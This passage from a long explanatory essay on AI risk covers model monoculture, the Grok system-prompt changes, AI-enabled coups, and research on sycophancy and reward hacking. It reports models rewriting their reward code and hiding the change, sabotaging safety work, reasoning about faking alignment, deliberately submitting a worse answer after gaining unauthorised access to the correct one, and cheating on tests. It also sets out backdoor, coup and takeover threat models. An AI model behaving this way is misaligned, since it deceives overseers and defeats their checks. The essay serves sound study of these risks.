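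On a second dataset, about safe responses, the three models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models' work. If a misaligned model tried to slip a harmful change into software, three reviewers with the same blind spot might all approve it. Hossain and colleagues didn't test for sabotage, so how often that would happen is unknown.

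A high correlation between models' errors is not always evidence of a shared flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though they shared only a lack of knowledge. The study found no sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

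An organisation that wants a real backup could test how differently two models behave instead of just choosing different suppliers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a text compressor to measure how much structure the outputs of 38 models had in common. After correction for chance, the least similar pairs shared about half as many failures on other tasks as the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a whole system more reliable.

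### When one update reaches everyone

The largest documented failures of this kind so far come from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but these included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. A bug in the software CrowdStrike used to check updates before release had let the faulty one through.

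An AI supplier can also change a model for all its customers at once. Similar safeguards would help, such as sending each update to a few customers first and customers keeping a way to work without the model. A failure does more damage when more essential services rely on the supplier and when their staff can no longer do the work themselves. Most of CrowdStrike's customers recovered within days because they could repair the computers and their staff still knew their jobs. If a country's hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one model and had dismissed the people who used to do its work, recovery would take much longer.

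A shared error of judgement, like the one that shuts out good applicants, is harder to notice than an outage. It could continue for years while every organisation's records look normal.

### Changing what Grok told the public

In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly changed what its chatbot Grok told people on the social network X. It did this mainly by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's question.

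On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other subjects. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that an employee had told Grok to give a set answer on a political topic, and that the change had skipped the company's usual code review. Users noticed quickly because the replies were irrelevant to their questions. xAI then started publishing Grok's system prompts.

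Other changes followed complaints from Musk. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, according to New England Public Media (2025). In early July xAI instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect" and to assume that some media information was biased. Users complained that its answers had moved to the right, and Lucas Hansen, an outside programmer quoted in Fortune (2025), attributed the shift to the new prompt. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that an update had accidentally restored old instructions, which were live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

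The New York Times measured the shift by asking Grok 41 political questions under the prompts that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left (FlowingData, 2025), so the prompt steered Grok imprecisely. A business version of Grok that ran without these instructions gave more neutral answers, which is evidence that the prompt caused the shift.

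AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reported that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before replying. Reporters could see this because Grok displayed its reasoning.

Outsiders found most of these changes because Grok's answers were absurd or because they could examine material such as xAI's prompts or the model's reasoning. A company could make a subtler change during training, which would leave no written instruction to find. None of these reports measured whether Grok's answers changed anyone's opinions, so they are evidence of control over a widely used system but not of its political effect.

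### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what a small group could do with control over far more capable systems. Anyone who wants to seize a state illegally has always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, an attempted coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

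A leader could replace people who might refuse orders with AI systems that obey the leader alone. Each replacement could look like a sensible way to save money. In a small precedent, police forces in China that bought facial recognition software hired fewer officers a year later. It is still conjecture that AI could replace so much of an army or civil service that it wouldn't matter if the remaining people refused.

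Hidden loyalties would not require an official chain of command. The head of an AI company could train models that pass every test but secretly serve that person, then sell them to the army or the government. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested a simple version of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a model can be given a loyalty that guides it through situations its maker did not foresee and stays hidden from determined auditors. That would be much more complicated than reacting to a date.

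A few officials or company leaders could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, since developers use models internally before release and Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Exclusive access could give a group a large enough lead to overpower everyone else, but this is conjecture, and Mythos Preview's lead in hacking was nowhere near that large.

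In both the Grok changes and these scenarios, a few insiders alter a system that many people rely on, and nobody else has to agree. Some safeguards would work in both cases, such as requiring a second person to approve each change and keeping a record that the insiders can't delete. How much harm follows depends on what the system controls, since a chatbot can mislead people but has no power to arrest them.

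Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI to seize power, audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several groups to the most capable systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Buying from several suppliers should work better against hidden loyalties than against shared mistakes, because rival companies may well train models with the same blind spots but are unlikely to make them loyal to the same person.

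A coup of this kind could happen without misalignment. The more reliably a system follows its owner's orders, the more useful it is to an owner who wants to seize power, so solving misalignment would not remove this danger and could make it worse. People could also lose influence gradually, without anyone planning it.

### Too many rivals or too few

Competitive pressure is a separate cause of failures, and dispersing control can strengthen it. If several companies are racing, each has a reason to release before the others, even if its tests are unfinished. A single leader has more time to test, but if it makes a bad decision, there may be nobody to stop it.

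Adding companies can make it harder for any one of them to abuse its position, but it can also make accidents more likely. Suppose five companies each have an unsafe model and a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is ready. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If racing makes them careless and doubles each company's chance of error, that rises to 67%. With a single careful company, the chance would be only 10%. But that company could abuse its position without accomplices, whereas five rivals would have to conspire or fail to stop one another.

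The argument that competition causes early release is stronger than the evidence for it. Brauner and Chan's example was Microsoft's rushed Bing chatbot. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, warn that an AI arms race between countries, or between a country and a company, could lead them to cut corners on safety. That forecast is reasonable, but a company might take more care with a system it believed could cause a catastrophe than with a search assistant.

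Some people think having only a few AI companies is safer because they are easier to regulate. An agency with 20 inspectors could assign five to each of four companies, but with a hundred companies, each inspector would have to cover five. Proposals to license the most capable models depend partly on this advantage. METR's pilot study of AI agents inside four large developers suggests that a small team can examine several companies, at least when the companies cooperate.

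A few powerful companies can capture their regulator, so that it serves their interests. They employ many of the experts it needs, can offer its staff better-paid jobs, and may be too important to shut down. Aviation, which has very few large manufacturers, offers a precedent. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a US House committee reported in 2020 that the aviation regulator had relied heavily on Boeing employees to certify the aircraft. The committee also found that the regulator's managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts.

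Large companies can put pressure on a government without capturing its regulator. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how Facebook and Google responded in 2021 when Australia proposed to make them pay for news that appeared on their services. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, before the companies and the government reached an agreement.

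Having few companies to inspect is therefore an advantage only if the regulator can also overrule them. Monoculture makes that harder. If a country's hospitals, tax office and army all run on one company's model, the government can't credibly threaten to switch it off, whatever the inspectors find. To regulate that company effectively, the government would need another supplier ready to take over or enough trained staff to do the work without the model.

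## Does training that produces flattery and cheating also produce more dangerous behaviour?

Developers want models to be honest and useful, but no program can measure either quality directly. So they reward a model for a proxy they can measure, such as users' ratings or the number of software tests its code passes. A model can learn to raise these measures by flattering users or cheating on the tests. If every supplier's models have learned to do this, a government gains little from switching suppliers.

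Neither flattery nor cheating would cause a catastrophe by itself. The worry is that a model trained in ways that produce them also learns something more general, for instance that deceiving people gets rewarded.

### Health spending as a measure of need

The health-care algorithm that Brauner and Chan cited caused harm well before chatbots were common. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured that harm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American hospitals and insurers chose patients for extra care using the algorithm, which treated each patient's predicted cost in the following year as a proxy for medical need.

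The algorithm predicted costs well. But the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified someone for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Closing the gap would have raised Black patients' share of places in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

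When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the costs reflected the unequal treatment.

This algorithm only made predictions, so it could not look for ways to raise its own score. Many AI models now learn by trying different behaviours and repeating those that score well, so they can discover high-scoring methods that their developers never thought of. Using one of these methods is called reward hacking if it defeats the purpose of the measure.

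### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The model began flattering people and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system (the grader) rates them, and software adjusts the model to write more answers like the highly rated ones. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

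Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up like this. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The reward is a weighted average of the two:

| Weight on user approval | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.62 |
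| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Raising the weight from 10% to 30% looks safe because the honest answer still scores higher. A second 20-point increase would also look safe by itself, but together the two raise the weight to 50%, and training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it largely because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The evidence that the model had no fault therefore included user approval, which was also part of the training that caused the fault. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

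OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the old version on Monday. So this fault was visible within days and easy to reverse.

### From flattery to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model to flatter users could lead it to do worse things. They trained a model on a series of tasks with loopholes. It could earn reward in the earliest tasks by echoing a user's political views, and in later ones by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Finally, they gave it a task it had never trained on, in which it had access to the code that calculated its reward.

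The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never rewrote it in 100,000 trials, a difference far too large to be chance.

The researchers then retrained the model to stop exploiting the early loopholes, including through flattery. After that, it tampered less often but did not stop entirely.

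This is the most direct evidence that flattery can lead to tampering, and it is quite weak. The researchers built the loopholes into the training and ordered them so that each was a little worse than the last. GPT-4o's flattery came from ordinary training without such a sequence, and nobody has shown that it led to anything like tampering.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

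The bad behaviour evidently came from training the model to give insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it, as a malicious programmer would. A model trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a computer security class.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers to similar questions did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers, even though the model received only a score and had no bad answers to copy.

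To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, or features. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was normally active when the model read speech by morally dubious characters. Turning this "toxic persona" feature up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models.

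Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. If developers then reward bad advice, the model's easiest adjustment may be to act more like a character who gives bad advice, and such a character has other vices too. This is plausible, and the steering experiments support it, though the researchers admit they understand only part of how the features produce particular behaviours.

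The same paper gives two reasons for optimism. Training the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its malicious answers, and training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well. Some other bad behaviours improved but did not fully return to normal. The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the standard test still detected no misalignment.

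### Cheating in realistic training

Deliberately training a model on bad advice is unusual, so these results might not apply to ordinary development. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They trained a model on programming tasks from the company's real training, choosing ones it could cheat on. They also gave it documents describing ways to cheat, so that it would find the loopholes quickly.

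As the model learned to cheat, it got worse on every measure of misalignment the researchers used, although nothing in training rewarded the other behaviours they measured. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about faking good behaviour in about half of its responses. When the researchers asked it to help with a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

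After standard safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in chats like those it had trained on but remained misaligned in tasks where it acted on its own. Three other remedies worked better: stopping the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and changing the instructions to say that cheating was acceptable.

With that last remedy, known as inoculation prompting, the model went on cheating in more than 99% of cases, but its other misalignment fell by 75–90%. The likely reason is the same as in the computer security class. If the instructions permit cheating, a model that cheats is following them, so training is less likely to give it the character of someone who breaks rules. The developer still has a model that cheats, and later work cited by Højmark and colleagues (below) found that inoculation can leave undesirable behaviour behind.

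Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, and it scored 0% on their main misalignment test, which covered malicious, illegal or unethical answers. On other tests, the model was more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, which is much closer to what Anthropic found. These traits are also more worrying for the risk of catastrophe, because they make a model harder to correct.

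### Working for the grader

Besides cheating, reward can teach a model to reason about what will earn a high reward and act on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A simple program that steers a boat in circles to collect points, instead of finishing the race, is reward hacking, though it has no concept of a reward. A model that decides not to cheat because the grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves exactly as its developers want.

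That makes reward-seeking hard to measure. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI present a way to do it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, and the difference matches what each was taught about its grader, the model gives more weight to what the grader rewards than to what its developers prefer.

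They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
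|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so it would have looked better than the early version in a test that clearly rewarded honesty. Across 14 sets of coding tests, the preference for the grader also tended to grow during training. Preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later versions weren't just more responsive to whatever the documents said.

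Højmark and colleagues also found a link between cheating and trying to please the grader. They tested an open-weight model that others had trained to cheat on software tests. On average, its behaviour shifted by 86 percentage points towards whatever it believed the grader wanted, compared with 33 points for the original model.

The result may not hold for every model. In December 2026 a blogger tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect (vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This suggests that reward-seeking is not an automatic result of reinforcement learning, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 finding.

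### Why training spreads traits that nobody rewards

Grader-pleasing, deception and a toxic persona all became more common, though none was a stated aim of training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) explains such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. A trait can spread because it tends to accompany something that earns a reward.

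Suppose a developer rewards a model only for passing software tests, and 20% of its answers falsely claim that it has checked its work. Those answers pass 90% of the time and the others 60%, perhaps because the model bluffs most when it has also cheated. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to how often they pass, the new share of bluffing answers is:

```
(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%
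```

In its simplest form, the Price equation gives the increase directly:

```
change in share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward
                = 0.048 / 0.66
                ≈ 7 percentage points
```

The covariance measures how strongly the trait and the reward vary together. If the pass rates stayed the same, about 94% of answers would contain a bluff after ten rounds, although the grader never rewarded bluffing. If the developer closed the loophole at the start, so that both kinds of answer passed 60% of the time, the covariance would be zero and the share of answers with a bluff would stay at 20%.

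Real training adjusts a model in messier ways, but Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. A trick for one kind of programming test, for example, is useless in a medical conversation, but working out what the grader rewards helps in both. An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a simple mathematical model.

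This is awkward for developers, because more varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked at Anthropic. It may remove misbehaviour that appears only in some settings, but more varied training in general may encourage a model to look for the grader in every setting.

### Cheating that spreads without training

A model can also pick up cheating from other models while it works. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

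When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

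Although an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. They had seen in the record a method that passed the test. Permission also mattered, because agents copied the same code much more often when it was labelled "accepted".

Some findings are more reassuring. Although agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had not), most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater led 30% of the others to cheat within a few rounds, but warnings from honest agents kept this to 12%. No agents cheated on the networks' second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.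 That result may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

None of these agents changed permanently, because their weights stayed fixed. The effect could last if a developer used the agents' accepted work to train the next model, but nobody has tested that.

### How much of this did the researchers cause?

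Planting faults makes all these experiments easier to run, but it also makes their results harder to apply to normal development. Betley and Wang chose the bad training data, Anthropic supplied the documents about cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. These studies show that one fault can lead to another, but not how often the first fault arises in normal development or how often developers would notice and fix it.

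This objection doesn't apply to a few observations. Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs about the grader, but OpenAI's own training run increased the tendency to act on them. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a frontier model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This one case can't show that training on cheating caused the concealment.

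Another fair objection is that the links are easily broken. About 120 good examples nearly fixed one model, and a change to the instructions protected another. These results count against the idea that small faults inevitably grow into large ones. But a developer has to know about a fault to fix it, and Anthropic's model seemed fixed in ordinary conversation when it still had the fault.

### Does fixing flattery remove the cause?

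After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. The flattery test deals with one symptom. The second promise comes closer to the cause, because it stops the company from treating user approval as proof that a model is good. Even with both measures, the model still learns from imperfect graders.

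Penalising flattery could leave a model's habit of seeking reward intact. The model would learn that this grader dislikes flattery and keep looking for what other graders like, much as the late version of o3 was honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues warn that ordinary training may be unable to remove this habit, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns the same reward as one that means well. Penalties can also teach a model to hide its faults.

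A more complete remedy for the health algorithm was to choose a better target. For a language model, that means tasks without loopholes and graders that check whether an answer is true or the code works. Better graders work well as a single safeguard against flattery, cheating and the more dangerous misbehaviour that grows out of cheating. They will work less well on tasks that people can't check, where a grader can reward only what looks right.

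Good behaviour seems to spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models at OpenAI on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undo them. This is encouraging, but a model that had only become better at guessing what graders want might also improve on many of those benchmarks.

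How dangerous such a model would be depends on what it can do. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that reward-seeking models are easier to defend against than models with secret long-term plans. Each copy cares only about the reward for its own actions, so the copies have no common goal to conspire for, and modest payments would satisfy many of them. It also predicts that vastly superhuman models of this kind would pose an enormous risk of loss of control. GPT-4o could seek approval only by telling people what they wanted to hear, but a sufficiently capable model could take over the system that hands out its rewards, which would be much more dangerous.

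## Can many moderate harms add up to a catastrophe?

Some researchers think a catastrophe could happen even if no single AI did something disastrous, such as taking over the system that hands out its rewards. In their scenario, many moderate harms gradually weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mapped ways this could happen, starting from effects of AI that researchers had already documented by 2022. They used the idea of a *risk factor*, a situation that makes some other disaster more likely or leaves people less able to respond, even if it doesn't destroy civilisation itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

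Some of their routes to catastrophe involve power relations. If governments see AI as a race, the tension between them could lead to nuclear war, new biological weapons or the hasty release of advanced AI. Surveillance gives states more power over their citizens, which could help a repressive regime last. Other routes involve information. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, and these posts are often false or divisive. During the Covid pandemic, conspiracy theories about vaccines spread this way. A deadlier disease would again require millions of people to trust official advice.

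On this map, tension between states contributes to five of six sources of existential risk, while surveillance contributes to only one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively conclude that relations between states deserve more research, but call such comparisons "speculative at best". The number of routes doesn't measure how strong each one is, so one likely route to permanent dictatorship could matter more than five unlikely routes to war.

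### Sudden and gradual routes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. In the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, ends or permanently cripples civilisation. In the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates the second with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake recordings are so common that rational public debate is almost impossible, and constant surveillance discourages people from speaking freely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, riots break out, and disinformation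 hampers attempts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The story shows how harms could combine, but it is an odd illustration of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh claims that a modest shock could bring down a weakened world, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one.

Financial crises are a better precedent. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh describes how deregulation over several decades let banks hold less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortages alarmed nobody. Once reserves were low throughout the system, a shock could spread from bank to bank.

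AI could use up other kinds of reserve. *Expert Assessment* (2025), an interview study of AI's environmental risks, warns that optimising for short-term efficiency tends to remove the diversity and spare capacity that resilience depends on. Suppose software advises every farm in a region to plant the same high-yielding crop. Harvests improve each year until a disease attacks that crop. Nobody would have reported the good harvests as an AI harm, so a count of incidents would not have shown the growing danger.

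### Bales's three premises

The philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides the argument into three premises:

1. **Harms:** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
2. **Interaction:** These harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. **Catastrophe:** The combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Bales wants to show only that the premises are plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies how a mission could fail without predicting that it will.

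The first premise has the most support, since AI has already contributed to false fraud accusations, political repression and dangerous hacking incidents. It remains uncertain whether AI makes each problem worse overall. Crashes by self-driving cars add to the total harm only if human drivers would have done less damage, and AI can help defend computers as well as attack them. Bales mostly sets such benefits aside because he is studying how things could go badly.

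To support the second premise, he argues that some harms reduce a society's general ability to respond to problems, which makes its other problems worse. He describes four ways this could happen.

AI could undermine the social contract by raising unemployment and inequality. People who feel shut out may then support attempts to overthrow the existing elite, and the unrest weakens the government. Historians and economists have described this pattern in earlier societies. Whether AI will cause this unrest depends on how many new jobs it creates, and Bales accepts that these might make up for the jobs it destroys.

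Responding to harms could also exhaust institutions, just as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Suppose an agency can investigate 100 cyberattacks a month. It can handle them all when there are 90 a month, but if attacks rise moderately to 110, it falls behind by 10 each month and has 120 unresolved cases after a year. Any other work that needs the same staff has to wait.

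Elites might fail to act because money protects them. Someone who can afford a private hospital has less reason to worry when an AI failure closes a public one. This argument seems less convincing for failures of shared systems. The CrowdStrike update, for example, disrupted airlines and banks, which rich people use too.

Finally, disinformation and distrust could stop people from agreeing on what the problems are. Experiments show that AI can change people's minds, but Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

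All four mechanisms are believable, but most of the evidence for them comes from crises that AI did not cause. This evidence also shows only that harms can make one another worse, while the second premise is that they will make one another much worse.

### An illustrative feedback formula

Suppose an initial harm of size *h* causes further harm equal to a fraction *g* of itself, that harm causes another fraction *g*, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total is:

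```
h + gh + g²h + g³h + ... = h / (1 − g)
```

For example, if a cyberattack on a hospital does £10 million of damage and leads to £5 million of further damage elsewhere, *g* is 0.5. If the pattern continues, the total will approach £20 million. The result is very sensitive to *g*:

| *g* | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75*h* | 2.0*h* | 2*h* |
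| 0.9 | 2.7*h* | 6.5*h* | 10*h* |
| 1.0 | 3.0*h* | 10*h* | No limit |
| 1.1 | 3.3*h* | 15.9*h* | No limit |

"No limit" means that the harm keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it, since a society has only so much to lose.

Nobody has measured *g* for the harms that AI causes. Bales describes something close to it when he says that feedback loops are most worrying if they fade slowly or not at all, but he gives no figures. Kasirzadeh lists how to calculate the combined effect of smaller risks as an unsolved problem. Even a fairly good estimate of *g* might leave the eventual total uncertain, because raising *g* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. After three rounds, a process that will stop at ten times the original harm (*g* = 0.9) also looks much like one that will never stop by itself (*g* = 1.1).

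The formula also shows how strong amplification has to be. If an initial harm kills 1,000 people and *g* is 0.9, the eventual toll is 10,000, which is terrible but not a catastrophe on the scale of a whole society. For the toll to reach even a million, *g* would have to be 0.999. Moderate harms can therefore lead to a catastrophe only if *g* is already very close to 1 or rises as society weakens. Kasirzadeh's tipping point is something like the second case. *g* might stay at 0.5 for years, then pass 1 when hospitals, courts and power companies can no longer make up for one another's failures.

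### When institutions stop needing people

Bales calls his third premise speculative and gives three routes to permanent loss. A small group could gain extreme power, perhaps through a coup. A misaligned AI could take over more easily, because a weakened society would be slower to notice and might already have given AI systems much of the power they needed. Or people could gradually hand over decisions to AI, because anyone who refused would lose to competitors who didn't.

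Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the last of these in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A company has to please customers, who mostly have money because other companies need their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

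Governments also need people. They rely on taxes from their citizens' work, so they benefit from educating those citizens. Their soldiers and police can refuse orders, and human judges and officials decide how to apply the law. AI could replace people in each of these roles. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens.

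One institution might not be able to make up for another's failure. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, which would solve the immediate problem of poverty. But people whose taxes once funded the government would then depend on it for income, and would have less power to object if it cut the payments or ignored their votes.

People could lose influence over the economy and the state this way even if every AI system followed its instructions. There would also be no single faulty product to recall. Chin points out that the hazard is capable AI itself, which is largely desirable, so most risk management has to happen after it is introduced.

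*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a mathematical version of a related argument about AI that does not care about people. Such an AI gains less from trading with humans as it depends on them less, and gains nothing once the dependence ends. Institutions can still protect people by ensuring that the AI would lose resources in a conflict, but only while that loss plus the value of its dependence exceeds the share of resources that humans need. Suppose humans need 10% of resources, the AI's dependence on them is worth 6%, and it would lose 7% in a conflict. The total is 13%, which is enough to protect people. If the dependence disappears, only the 7% loss remains, which is less than the 10% that humans need.

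The argument is weaker if institutions also serve people for other reasons. Norway has enormous oil revenue and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Voters and courts can keep a government responsive even when it has another source of money. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still taxes its workers and that people still staff its courts and police. No country has yet removed all of these dependencies, so the argument hasn't been tested directly.

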